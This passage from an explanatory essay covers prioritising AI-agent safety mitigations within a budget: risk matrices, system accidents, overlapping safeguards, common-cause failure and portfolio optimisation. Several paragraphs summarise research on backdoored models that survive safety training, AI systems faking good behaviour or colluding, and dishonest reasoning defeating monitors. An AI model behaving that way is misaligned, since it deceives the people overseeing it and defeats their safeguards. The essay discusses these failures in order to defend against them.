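Many organisations score each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and again for severity, instead of estimating probabilities. They then multiply the two scores or look up a colour in a grid known as a risk matrix. The UK government's National Risk Register uses such a matrix.

Multiplying the scores can reverse the order of two risks. Suppose a score of 1 covers values up to 0.2, a score of 2 covers values up to 0.4, and so on:

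| Risk | Likelihood | Impact | Likelihood × impact | Scores | Product of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 3 and 3 | 9 |
| Y | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 2 and 4 | 8 |

X gets the higher score, although Y's expected loss is nearly twice as large. X's values lie just above the bottom of their bands and Y's lie at the top of theirs, but the scores don't reflect this. The band numbers are also arbitrary. Numbering the same five bands 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 would make X and Y tie at 16. Krisper explains that the scores are ordinal, which means they express only an order. A 4 is worse than a 2 but not necessarily twice as bad, so multiplying the scores has no definite meaning.

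Colours have the same problem. Krisper retells an example in which Cox compared two fuel leaks using a US military standard. One leak spills an ounce five times an hour, or 52.5 pounds a week. The other spills 10 pounds once a week. Both get the top frequency rating, but each one-ounce spill counts as negligible, so the larger leak gets a medium risk rating and the smaller one a high rating.

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that a matrix can even do worse than chance when severe events are rare and mild ones common. Take a two-by-two grid, with both axes divided at 0.5, and suppose that frequency always equals 0.75 minus severity. A risk with a severity of 0.3 and a frequency of 0.45 is low on both, so the grid rates it low. A risk with a severity of 0.6 and a frequency of 0.15 is high on one, so the grid rates it medium. But multiplying severity by frequency gives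 0.135 and 0.09, so the low-rated risk is larger. The same is true of every pair of low-rated and medium-rated risks on this line, so anyone using the ratings to choose the larger risk would always be wrong, while someone choosing at random would be right half the time.

It is less clear how often this happens in practice. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) tested the argument on 12 infections that patients in Canada could catch from donated blood. The more severe infections were much rarer (a correlation of −0.81), so the conditions for Cox's problem were present, but the matrix never ranked a smaller risk above a larger one. The researchers produced a reversal only when they added four invented infections based on a curve fitted to the data. They conclude that matrices should inform decisions but not determine them.

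The test is fairly weak, because it used only 12 infections and the researchers chose the severity values themselves, in powers of ten. The matrix also gave the same low rating to risks that differed by a factor of 1,000, so the colour would not help a health service choose between two of them.

A more basic limitation for a developer with a budget is that colours can't be added. Vatanpour and colleagues quote an international standard which states that no particular number of low risks amounts to a medium one. A mitigation that slightly reduces ten risks may therefore change no colours and appear worthless. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* recommends using the matrix as a screening tool, to decide which risks to treat first and which need no further attention for now. That is reasonable if the screening errs towards keeping risks in. The document also allows one matrix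 to cover harm to people, money and reputation, but only if the organisation can express them in common terms, so a matrix doesn't avoid the need for weights.

### Accidents that no single failure explains

Every method so far starts from a list of things that might go wrong. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, has argued for decades that such lists miss an important class of accidents. Her main example in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) is a chemical reactor in England. Its programmers were told that if any fault occurred, the computer should sound an alarm and leave all the controls as they were. A gearbox signalled low oil just after catalyst had entered the reactor, when the computer had only begun to increase the flow of cooling water. The computer sounded the alarm and kept the flow low, so the reactor overheated and released its contents into the air.

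The computer and the valves all worked as specified. Adding up the risks of each part failing would have missed this accident, even with perfect estimates of their likelihood. Making the parts more reliable would not have prevented it. Leveson concludes that safety is a property of the whole system, so nobody can judge whether a valve is safe without knowing what surrounds it. The sociologist Charles Perrow had made a related argument after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. *Beyond Normal Accidents* recounts his view that accidents are inevitable in some systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways and depend closely on each other.

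The developer's agent could fail in a similar way. Suppose action monitoring stops the agent because a command looks suspicious while the agent is halfway through moving a customer's database. The monitor and the agent have both done what their designers intended, but the database is now unusable. The table of risks has no row for this, and the table of mitigations lists only the benefits of monitoring.

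A more recent accident shows how people can know about a risk and still assign it the wrong probability. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), Leveson analyses a 2014 explosion at Shell's Moerdijk plant in the Netherlands. An automatic system shut a line to keep liquid out of the flare, which also trapped the gas building up in the reactor. The staff believed a runaway reaction was impossible because earlier tests had shown that the catalyst didn't react with the liquid used to warm it. The catalyst's composition had since changed, and nobody had repeated the tests. If asked how likely a runaway reaction was, the staff would presumably have given a probability close to zero.

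Leveson defines risk by how well a system's controls enforce its safety constraints, such as a maximum pressure, instead of by probability and severity. In her method, STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), analysts name the losses to prevent, diagram who or what controls each process, look for control actions that would be unsafe, and work out what could lead to them. This analysis should reveal unsafe actions such as stopping an agent in the middle of a task.

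There is some evidence that STPA finds more than HAZOP, an established method that looks for deviations from normal operation. Leveson describes a comparison by Jamal and colleagues (2022) in which separate expert teams applied the two methods to a fertiliser plant. The HAZOP team proposed 436 actions but missed a requirement for a gas valve that later played a part in a hydrogen fire. Neither team knew about the fire. However, the comparison covers only one plant, and Leveson developed STPA herself. She also acknowledges that very few scientific comparisons exist.

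STPA can identify a dangerous interaction, but it doesn't determine how the developer should spend 9 units. Someone still has to decide whether preventing that interaction is worth more than preventing a leak. The obvious step is to add the interaction to the list of risks, with its own likelihood and impacts. The objection is therefore stronger against how teams list risks than against adding up the losses afterwards.

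Touzet and colleagues accept Leveson's point that nobody can establish safety by adding up separate failure probabilities, and they offer Bayesian networks as part of the answer. A network could represent how the closed line and the chemical reaction both contributed to the pressure of the trapped gas at Moerdijk, but it could not have predicted a reaction that all the experts had ruled out. Standard networks also can't contain loops, such as when the agent's behaviour changes how people supervise it and their supervision changes its behaviour. Analysts can get round this by giving each month its own copy of the network, but this requires many more estimates.

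Likelihoods can also drift after the analysis is finished. Before the 1984 disaster at the Bhopal chemical plant in India, managers under pressure to cut costs eliminated refrigeration, postponed maintenance and reduced the workforce. Each decision weakened a different protection, but all had the same cause. A network with a node for cost-cutting could represent this if the analyst thought to include that node and someone kept its value up to date.

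## Estimating what mitigations achieve alone and together

With no mitigations, the developer's expected loss is 0.350. How much a mitigation lowers that figure depends on how well it works and on which other mitigations the developer has bought.

### Benefit alone and marginal benefit

Gay and colleagues print a model that is small enough to work through by hand. It has three objectives, with weights of 1, 2 and 3, and two risks that are certain to occur unless a mitigation reduces them. Risk 1 destroys 10% of the objective with weight 1 and 30% of the objective with weight 2. Risk 2 destroys 20% of the objective with weight 1. A cheap mitigation, costing 11, removes 90% of risk 1 and 30% of risk 2. An expensive one, costing 22, removes 40% of risk 1 and does nothing about risk 2. Running the model gives the following totals for attainment, which would be 6 if nothing went wrong:

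| Mitigations chosen | Cost | Total attainment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5.10 |
| Cheap one | 11 | 5.79 |
| Expensive one | 22 | 5.38 |
| Both | 33 | 5.818 |

The expensive mitigation adds 0.28 alone but only 0.028 on top of the cheap one. It acts only on risk 1, and the cheap mitigation has already removed 90% of that risk, so only a tenth of the benefit is left. The cheap mitigation adds 0.69 alone and 0.438 on top of the expensive one. The joint gain of 0.718 therefore can't be divided between the two in a single way, because each mitigation gets more credit when the analyst counts it first than when the analyst counts it second.

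In the running example, the reductions in expected loss are:

| Mitigation | Benefit alone | Benefit on top of the other three |
|---|---|---|
| M1: input and output classifier | 0.111 | 0.054 |
| M2: safety training | 0.119 | 0.031 |
| M3: restricted execution environment | 0.119 | 0.049 |
| M4: action monitoring | 0.088 | 0.026 |

The four mitigations' standalone benefits add up to 0.44, which is more than the entire expected loss. If each mitigation's supporters quoted its standalone benefit, the developer might conclude that the four together would remove all risk. Safety training ties for the largest benefit when used alone but ranks third when added to the other three, because the classifier already deals with much of R1 (help to a malicious user), and the restricted environment and monitoring deal with much of R2 (agent exceeds its authorisation).

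Some mitigations depend on each other to work well. An alarm achieves nothing if nobody responds to it, and a response team achieves little if nobody tells it about incidents. Each would get an effectiveness near zero when assessed alone, so the product rule would also give the pair an effectiveness near zero. The simplest fix is to enter the alarm and the team as one mitigation with one price.

### The assumption of independence

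The product rule treats mitigations as independent, so each one removes the same fraction of what the others let through as it would remove alone. The classifier misses 30% of R1 and safety training misses 50%. Of 100 attempts at misuse, 30 would get past the classifier, training would stop half of those, and 15 would succeed.

The effectiveness table doesn't show which attempts each measure misses, so it doesn't determine how many succeed when training and the classifier are used together. If the 50 attempts that training misses include all 30 that the classifier misses, those 30 succeed and training adds no protection against R1. If they include none of the 30, no attempt succeeds. The combined success rate could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 30%.

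The share of a risk that gets past two mitigations is at most the smaller of their miss rates. It is at least the sum of the miss rates minus 1, or zero if that is negative. Safety training misses 70% of R2 and monitoring misses 50%, so between 20% and 50% gets past both. The product rule gives 35%.

With the classifier and safety training in place, R1's likelihood is 0.06 under the product rule but could be anywhere from 0 to 0.12. At the upper end, the expected loss is 0.022 higher, equivalent to 43 victims of misuse, and this difference could affect the choice of portfolio.

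The true figure is probably above 15%, because requests that are hard for one safeguard to recognise tend to be hard for another. Suppose half of the harmful requests are plain and half are disguised. The classifier misses 10% of the plain ones and 50% of the disguised ones, while training misses 20% and 80%. Their average miss rates are still 30% and 50%. If the two safeguards fail independently within each group, 2% of plain requests and 40% of disguised requests get past both, which makes 21% overall, compared with the 15% that the product rule predicts.

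The developer can measure this overlap by testing both safeguards on the same harmful requests. Suppose the classifier misses 300 of 1,000 requests, and the trained agent would have answered 210 of those 300. Training then stops only 30% of the requests that get past the classifier, so the developer should enter 0.3 instead of 0.5 whenever the portfolio includes the classifier. Testing each safeguard on a separate set of requests would not reveal the overlap.

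### Common causes

This kind of test works only if joint failures are frequent enough to observe. Nuclear engineers rarely see them, because a plant's backup pumps almost always start. One method they use is the beta factor, the fraction of a component's failures whose cause also disables all its duplicates. The cause might be a flood, a design fault, or a maintenance crew that makes the same mistake on every pump.

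Suppose each of two pumps fails to start once in 1,000 attempts. If their failures are independent, both fail once in a million attempts. With a beta factor of 0.1, a tenth of each pump's failures also disable the other pump, so both fail about once in 10,000 attempts, or 100 times as often. A third identical pump would reduce the independent estimate to one in a billion, but the estimate with common causes would stay at about one in 10,000. After the second pump, protecting against floods or using a different design would probably help more than adding another copy.

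Defence in depth means using several layers of protection in case one fails. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives an example with ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases, but if the techniques always fail on the same occasions, the chance is still 10% and nine of the ten add no protection.

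Between those extremes, the advantage shrinks quickly as the beta factor rises. The beta factor is the share of each technique's failures that come from a cause that defeats all ten. If that share is just a tenth, the joint failure rate is about 1%, which is 100 million times the independent estimate and no better than a single technique that fails 1% of the time.

The developer's safeguards are much less reliable than pumps, so assuming independence causes a proportionally smaller error. If half of the classifier's misses come from a cause that also defeats safety training, and the remaining failures are independent, about 21% of R1 gets past both safeguards, compared with 15% if all failures were independent. The proportional error is largest when there are many reliable layers, which is also when the estimated risk is lowest.

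### Whether AI safety techniques fail under the same conditions

Nobody has estimated a beta factor for AI safety techniques from a record of failures. Dung and Mai instead looked for shared weaknesses by argument. They took seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended and seven conditions under which such techniques might fail, then judged from the literature which conditions threaten which techniques.

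| Technique | How it works | Conditions that threaten it |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | People rate a system's answers and training favours the better ones | 5 |
| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | An AI system gives the ratings, following written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a more capable system | 6 |
| Debate | Two systems argue and a person picks the winner | 5, and 1 unclear |
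| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter a system's internal patterns for concepts such as honesty | 2 |
| Scientist AI | A system explains and predicts but does not pursue goals | 1, and 2 unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker AI systems, and training passes on the combined skill | 2 |

The conditions include an AI system learning early on to fake good behaviour, a sudden jump in capability, and collusion between AI systems. Another is that judging work is hardly easier than doing it, which would undermine every technique that depends on ratings.

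The same six conditions threaten AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation, and five of the six also threaten human feedback. Developers can most easily add these three techniques to their current methods, but adding one to another may therefore achieve much less than its results alone suggest. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better. The only condition that threatens both is dangerous generalisation from training to new situations, which threatens six of the seven techniques. However, as far as Dung and Mai know, nobody has built debate into a leading general-purpose system.

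Experiments provide some evidence that different mitigations can fail together. Dung and Mai cite work by Hubinger and colleagues (2024) on a model with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave. Training on human feedback, examples of good behaviour, and difficult inputs could all fail to remove it, even in combination.

Dung and Mai acknowledge that their analysis is tentative. They write that the AI systems involved in iterated amplification might deceive people or collude, but their table marks the technique as safe from both. Changing those two marks would double the number of failure conditions counted for it. The table also gives no probabilities. Two techniques might each have a 10% chance of failing under the same condition and still fail on different occasions, so a count of shared conditions can't be converted into a beta factor. One of the seven conditions is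 that developers won't pay for the technique, which is better treated as a cost when a developer is choosing within a budget.

Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique with unusual weaknesses to a more reliable one that fails in familiar ways. The developer could apply the same reasoning to R1. Suppose it can add either safety training, which misses 50% of attempts, or a second classifier, which misses 30%. If the second classifier misses 24 of the 30 attempts that the first one missed, 24% of R1 remains. Safety training would leave 21%, even with the overlap between plain and disguised requests, so it is the better addition despite missing more attempts on its own.

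Their analysis covers training and design methods, not monitoring or other outside controls. They consider outside controls promising partly because they work so differently from those methods. This is encouraging for the developer, since only M2 is a training method. But measures that look different may still have something in common. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a filter for Anthropic's Claude models. The filter includes a classifier adapted from Claude Haiku 4.5, and Anthropic's researchers tried it on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two models from one company may well share some blind spots, which a restricted environment made of ordinary software is less likely to have.

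### Measures that worsen other risks or undo each other

A mitigation can increase a risk it was not meant to affect. *SoK* (Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, 2023) surveys such effects in machine learning. One example is adversarial training, which teaches a model to cope with inputs that someone has altered to fool it. This makes the model more robust, but also makes it easier to find out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. If the data came from a clinic, this could reveal that the person was a patient.

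A defence against one risk can have side effects on others. Most of these side effects may come from overfitting, where a model does much better on its training data than on new data, and from memorising individual records. To predict a side effect, an analyst lists what a defence changes in the model and checks whether those changes make another risk larger or smaller. For example, adversarial training widens the difference between how the model responds to records it was trained on and how it responds to other records, and an attacker can use that difference to work out whose records were in the training data.

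The changes sometimes have opposing effects. Adversarial training also moves most training records farther from the boundary between the model's categories, which tends to protect them, so the analyst has to find out which effect is larger. Duddu and his co-authors used their framework to predict two previously unstudied interactions and confirmed both in experiments. But *Amulet* (2025), which presents software for testing these interactions, notes that no one has yet comprehensively evaluated the factors behind them.

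The effectiveness table can record side effects as negative numbers. Suppose M4 (action monitoring) keeps logs full of personal data, so that it increases R3 (data leak) by 20% instead of reducing it by 20%. The developer enters −0.2, and the product rule multiplies R3 by 1.2. The benefit of using M4 alone then falls from 0.088 to 0.067. People who propose a safeguard usually describe only the risk it is meant to reduce, so the developer should ask someone to check each row of the table for other risks that the safeguard might increase.

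Defences can also disable each other. For example, adversarial training can erase a watermark, which is a hidden response that an owner builds into a model to recognise stolen copies. This is because many watermarks work the same way as backdoors, which adversarial training suppresses.

Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024), in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, turned such cases into a procedure called Def\Con, which predicts whether two defences will conflict. It works roughly as follows:

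1. If both defences act at the same stage (before, during or after training), they conflict when the later one changes the whole model or all the data, because this overrides the earlier one.
2. If they act at different stages, they conflict when the earlier one relies on a weakness that the later one removes.
3. Otherwise, the developer can combine them.

The researchers compared Def\Con with a simpler rule under which two defences are compatible if and only if they act at different stages. They scored both on balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on conflicting and compatible pairs, so guessing scores about 50%. On eight combinations from earlier studies, Def\Con scored 90% and the simpler rule 40%. On 30 combinations the researchers tested themselves, the scores were 86% and 36%. The second result is more convincing because they had used earlier studies to refine Def\Con.

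The simple rule did worse than guessing, which is a reason not to assume that safeguards at different stages won't interfere. However, the experiments used small image classifiers that sorted pictures of clothes and judged whether faces were young, so the 86% may not hold for AI agents. The procedure also covers only whether each defence still works, not how much the combination reduces the model's usefulness.

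Dung and Mai's reasoning still suggests that the developer should measure M2's effectiveness on the version of the agent it will release. If the developer gives the agent safety training and later retrains it to write better code, the retraining may override some of the safety training. Dung and Mai cite experiments by Betley and colleagues (2025) in which training a model on the narrow task of writing insecure code made it misbehave in many unrelated areas.

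Some interactions are helpful. Differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's record can influence a model, also makes it harder to corrupt the model with bad data. Occasionally one defence already includes another, so a developer that pays for both gains nothing from the second. Duddu and colleagues give the example of a method that protects sensitive attributes and also ensures equal treatment of groups.

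Checking every pair takes longer as the list of mitigations grows. The developer's four mitigations form six pairs, but the 99 in the largest model that Gay and colleagues used form 4,851. A team with a long list could start with pairs that alter the same component and pairs that reduce the same large risk, where overlap matters most.

### What a safeguard costs

Developers rarely publish what a safeguard costs to run, but Anthropic's researchers have done so for two generations of classifiers that work much like M1.

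| | First version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing | 23.7%, relative to the model without classifiers | 3.5%, relative to the previous generation of the system |
| Refusals | 0.38 percentage points more, in 5,000 conversations | 0.05% of queries in real traffic |

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version gave strong protection against varied jailbreaks, including strategies absent from the classifiers' training data. There were about 19 additional refusals in the 5,000 conversations.

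The later version saves computing by working in two stages. A lightweight check looks at all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a more capable classifier. The researchers ran this two-stage system on a month of real traffic, from December 2025 to January 2026, in a "shadow deployment", which recorded its decisions without acting on them. It was the most robust of the systems they compared and needed the least additional computing.

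The overhead figures of 23.7% and 3.5% have different baselines, so they can't be compared directly. The refusal figures aren't strictly comparable either, because one is an increase and the other a total, and they use different units (conversations and queries). The later system probably adds much less overhead and is less intrusive, but we can't tell by how much from these figures.

Some of the queries that the later system would have refused were presumably harmful, so 0.05% is an upper limit on the share of that traffic it would have wrongly refused. Even that small share would be 5,000 refusals a year if the developer's agent handled 10 million requests. The developer should count the lost work either as a cost of M1 or as damage to an objective, but not both.

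Computing costs recur and grow with use, while a budget for mitigations is often a single sum. If running the agent costs the developer 20 units a year, an overhead of 23.7% adds 4.7 units, which is almost all of M1's price of 5. If use doubles, the classifier alone costs more than the whole budget of 9. Safety training costs about the same however many people use the agent, so the comparison between M1 and M2 depends on how much the agent is used.

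The developer should also estimate a mitigation's benefits and drawbacks at the same setting. A stricter classifier stops more misuse but also refuses more harmless requests. If the developer combines the effectiveness of a strict version with the refusals of a lenient one, the estimate describes a classifier that isn't available. It is better to enter the strict and lenient versions as separate mitigations and allow at most one of them in a portfolio.

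### What expert ratings can add

Most safeguards have no measurements like Anthropic's, and published lists of mitigations don't provide them. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) collects 831 mitigations from 13 documents, but many of the mitigations are listed without the risk they are supposed to reduce. About 30% fall under testing and auditing or risk management. Most of these help an organisation find or organise its risks, and testing reduces risk only if someone acts on the results.

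A large survey seems to come closer to what the developer needs. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk in a three-round Delphi study in late 2025. For each risk within their expertise, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses.

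They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts. Some of the average probabilities of catastrophic harm were:

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 22% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
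| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 17% | 7% |

The experts expected a sensible mitigation effort to reduce the severity of all 24 risks, but to leave each with at least a 5% chance of catastrophe. The number of risks with at least a 10% chance fell from 18 to five. Many experts attributed the remaining risk from power centralisation to economic forces, such as the advantages of companies that already own powerful systems. A developer can't change those forces with a classifier, so its effectiveness table would contain zeros for that risk.

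The difference between the two columns is harder to interpret. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Priority Risk View* ranks the risks by how much mitigations reduce their average severity, but this is not necessarily a ranking of how well mitigations work. Saeri and colleagues warn that their design can't separate three explanations for a large drop: experts may think the risk is easy to reduce, they may know that work on it is already under way, or the risk may have started higher and had further to fall.

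Risks with higher starting figures have more room to fall in percentage points, and comparing fractional reductions partly corrects for this. Dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics both fell by about 10 points, which is roughly 45% of the original figure for the first and nearly 60% for the second. Even these fractions don't measure effectiveness, because the experts weren't rating a particular mitigation. The researchers deliberately kept the scenario description short, and they accept that experts may have imagined different policies, such as better classifiers or an international treaty.

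On the five-point scale, average severity fell by between 0.36 and 0.53 for every risk. Realistic measures would be unlikely to work about equally well against privacy loss, unemployment and new weapons. Some experts may have lowered every rating by a similar amount just because the scenario included mitigations, without thinking through each risk. The scenario also described the mitigations as cost-effective, which could lead experts to expect an improvement.

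The survey didn't cover which mitigations work, what they cost or how they combine. Saeri and colleagues suggest a separate study of effectiveness and tractability. To help with a choice like the developer's, such a study would have to name the measures and have experts assess them in combination. For the classifier and safety training, each expert would rate R1 four times: with neither measure, with the classifier alone, with training alone, and with both.

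## Choosing mitigations within the budget

The developer's four mitigations can form 16 portfolios, including the empty one, and nine of these cost 9 units or less. Comparing nine portfolios takes a few minutes with a calculator. Organisations with longer lists of mitigations usually rely on shortcuts, which can go wrong even in this small example.

### A knapsack problem with overlap

For each mitigation i, let xᵢ be 1 if the developer buys it and 0 if not, let cᵢ be its cost, and let B be the budget. The developer wants the choice that minimises

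residual risk = Σₖ wₖ × min(1, Σⱼ pⱼdⱼₖ × ∏ᵢ (1 − eᵢⱼxᵢ))

while keeping the total cost Σᵢ cᵢxᵢ at or below B. This combines the three DDP equations, with xᵢ switching each mitigation on or off. In the running example no objective's expected loss reaches the cap of 1, so the residual risk is the sum of three terms, one for each risk:

- R1: 0.144 × (1 − 0.7x₁)(1 − 0.5x₂)
- R2: 0.155 × (1 − 0.3x₂)(1 − 0.6x₃)(1 − 0.5x₄)
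- R3: 0.051 × (1 − 0.2x₁)(1 − 0.5x₃)(1 − 0.2x₄)

The 0–1 knapsack problem is a simpler version of choosing mitigations within a budget. A hiker wants to pack the most valuable set of items without exceeding the bag's weight limit, and can't split or repeat any item. *Optimal allocation of limited resources among discrete risk-reduction options* (Todinov, 2014) describes how analysts apply this problem to safety budgets, with cost in place of weight and the amount of risk removed in place of value.

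The developer's mitigations overlap, so their standalone benefits don't add up to the benefit of the portfolio. The ordinary knapsack problem doesn't account for this overlap, because each item's value is the same regardless of which other items are selected.

### The best use of 9 units

No set of three mitigations fits within the budget, and any single mitigation leaves an expected loss of at least 0.23. That leaves the four pairs that fit within the budget, each of which results from a different selection rule.

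| Portfolio | Cost | Residual risk | Rule that selects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 and M4: classifier and monitoring | 8 | 0.153 | Check every portfolio |
| M2 and M4: safety training and monitoring | 7 | 0.167 | Highest benefit per unit of cost |
| M1 and M2: classifier and safety training | 9 | 0.171 | Largest sum of standalone benefits |
| M3 and M4: restricted environment and monitoring | 9 | 0.195 | Largest risk first |

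Funding mitigations for the largest risk first gives the worst result. R2 (agent exceeds its authorisation) contributes the most to expected loss, and the restricted environment reduces it most, so the developer spends 6 units there. R1 (help to a malicious user) is then the largest risk, but the remaining 3 units are not enough for either of the measures that reduce it. The developer spends the money on monitoring instead, and R1 is not reduced.

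Ranking by benefit per unit of cost does better. The ratios are 0.030 for safety training, 0.029 for monitoring, 0.022 for the classifier and 0.020 for the restricted environment. The developer buys the first two and has 2 units left, which is not enough for either of the others.

A greedy method recalculates the benefits after each selection. Once the developer has chosen safety training, monitoring adds 0.021 per unit and the classifier only 0.012, so the greedy method also selects M2 and M4.

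Replacing safety training with the classifier uses one of the unspent budget units and lowers the residual risk by 0.014, equivalent to 27 victims of misuse. The classifier costs more and looks worse than safety training when each is considered alone, but it overlaps with monitoring only slightly, on R3 (data leak), whereas safety training and monitoring both act on R2. The difference in residual risk is small enough that other plausible estimates could reverse it.

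### How much rankings lose

*Evaluating and Improving Risk Formulas for Allocating Limited Budgets* (Cox, 2012) used simulations to test simple rules for choosing which risks to reduce. Ranking risks by formulas such as probability times impact, as many commercial risk management products do, could achieve as little as 60% of the risk reduction from the best allocation of the same budget. Ranking by risk reduction per unit of cost achieved 98–100%, except at the smallest budgets, which covered very few risks.

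The simple formulas did badly because they measure how large a risk is, which is a poor predictor of how much of it the next unit of money would remove. A large risk may be expensive to reduce, or nobody may know how to reduce it.

Cox chose conditions that favoured the formulas, with independent components and risk reductions that didn't interact. The developer's mitigations do interact, and its budget buys only two of them. In the running example, ranking by benefit per cost achieves 93% of the best possible reduction, and funding the largest risk first achieves 79%. An organisation with hundreds of small, unrelated measures would probably lose little by using the cost-based ranking, since the money left over would be a small part of its budget.

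Rankings have another weakness when the measures' effects are uncertain. Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?*, argues that funding measures in ranked order fails to maximise the benefit when their risk reductions are correlated, because it can't spread the money across measures that succeed under different conditions.

For example, suppose a team can afford two of three equally priced monitors. The first two work only if the agent's written reasoning is honest, which has a 50% chance, and each would then prevent 20 incidents. The third inspects files, has an independent 50% chance of working, and would prevent 18. The expected benefits are 10, 10 and 9, so ranking by expected benefit selects the first two. Together they prevent 20 incidents on average but have a 50% chance of preventing none. Replacing one of them with the third monitor lowers the average to 19 and the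 chance of preventing none to 25%. A risk-averse team would probably make that swap, but neither the ranking nor minimising expected loss would recommend it, so such a team should also compare the portfolios' worst cases.

Nuclear engineers have traditionally chosen safety measures by ranking components by importance. One importance metric, risk reduction worth, divides the system's failure probability by what it would be if a given component never failed. Engineers improve the most important component, recalculate, and repeat until the money runs out. *Portfolio optimization of safety measures for reducing risks in nuclear systems* (Mancuso, Compare and colleagues, 2017) compares this procedure with a search over whole portfolios of measures for the airlock of a CANDU reactor. The airlock keeps the pressure in the reactor vault below the pressure outside so that contaminants can't escape.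 The portfolio search left considerably lower residual risk at different levels of cost.

*Bayesian approach for safety barrier portfolio optimization* (Mancuso, Compare and colleagues, 2017) goes through the importance procedure on the airlock and lists where it stalls:

1. A valve is the most important component, but there are two ways to improve it, and its importance doesn't settle which to buy.
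2. The tank comes next. The only measure for it is very expensive, and several cheap measures elsewhere might do more.
3. The valve and the doors then both need attention, and the budget may not cover both.
4. If the engineers return to the valve, they have to know whether two measures on it work as well together as their separate figures imply.

A procedure that evaluates one purchase at a time can miss the added benefit of buying two mitigations together, as the valve example shows. A calibration test costs 30 and makes failure 10 times less likely, while a sensor costs 40 and makes it 100 times less likely. If the two were independent, buying both would cost 70 and make failure 1,000 times less likely. In the model, buying both costs 60 and makes failure 10,000 times less likely.

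The airlock result shows that importance rankings can fail badly, but not how often they do, because the same group developed the method and chose the case. Losoi (2013), in *Optimaaliset riskinalentamisportfoliot*, found a system where the best order for securing components roughly matched their order on another importance measure. *Selection of projects primary and secondary mitigation actions through optimization methods* (2023) supports optimisation, though also from a single case analysed after the event. It found that an optimisation algorithm would have shortened the delay in an Italian nuclear decommissioning project and better balanced cost against the risks covered.

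### Diminishing returns and what they guarantee

Greedy selection is popular because it is fast and easy to explain. Whether it is also safe to use depends mainly on whether the benefit function has diminishing returns, a property mathematicians call submodularity. This means that adding a mitigation to a portfolio always helps at least as much as adding it to a larger portfolio that contains the first.

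DDP has diminishing returns as long as the cap never applies and no mitigation makes a risk worse. When the developer adds mitigation i to a portfolio, each risk j falls by the product of its initial contribution, eᵢⱼ, and the fraction of the risk that remains after the existing mitigations. Each further mitigation shrinks that fraction or leaves it unchanged, so the benefit of adding i never grows as the portfolio does.

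Suppose all mitigations cost the same and the budget pays for k of them. At any point, buying everything in the best portfolio would at least close the gap in risk reduction between the current portfolio and the best one. Because returns diminish, at least one of those k purchases would close at least 1/k of the gap. The greedy method picks the mitigation that reduces risk the most, so it closes at least as much. After k purchases, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the original, which is less than 37%. The greedy portfolio therefore removes at least 63% as much risk as the best one. Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher published this result in 1978.

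With unequal costs, choosing greedily by benefit per unit of cost has no such guarantee. Suppose the budget covers either of two measures but not both. One costs 1 and reduces risk by 0.02, and the other costs 9 and reduces it by 0.17. The greedy method selects the first because its ratio is better, and so achieves only about 12% of the possible benefit.

A simple fix is to compare the greedy portfolio with the best single affordable mitigation and keep whichever removes more risk. This guarantees about 32% of the largest risk reduction the budget allows. The greedy portfolio plus the first mitigation that didn't fit would together reach at least 63%, so one of the two must reach at least half of that. Sviridenko showed in 2004 how to guarantee the full 63%. The method greedily completes every affordable set of three mitigations, then picks the best of the resulting portfolios and all affordable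 sets of one or two. With 99 mitigations, there are at most 156,849 sets of three to start from, which a computer can easily handle.

These guarantees describe the worst case, and the greedy result is usually much closer to the best one, as with the 93% above. But they apply to the risk removed, not the risk that remains. If the best portfolio would reduce expected loss from 0.35 to 0.01, one that removes only 63% as much risk would leave 0.135, more than 13 times as much as the best portfolio leaves.

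### When returns increase

DDP's cap can reverse the pattern. Suppose three risks are certain to occur and each has an impact of 0.6 on the same objective. Their impacts sum to 1.8, which the cap reduces to 1.

| Risks eliminated | Sum of impacts | Loss after the cap | Gain from the last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | 1 | |
| 1 | 1.2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |

If eliminating each risk costs 3, a budget of 9 is enough to eliminate all three and save the whole objective. But eliminating the first risk has no benefit by itself, so a greedy method would spend the money on anything else that had a benefit, however small.

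Replacing the cap with the formula that multiplies surviving fractions doesn't solve this. The loss then falls from 0.936 to 0.84, 0.6 and 0, so the gains are 0.096, 0.24 and 0.6. The gains really do grow in this situation, because when several events would each ruin the same thing, preventing one of them achieves little until the others are also under control.

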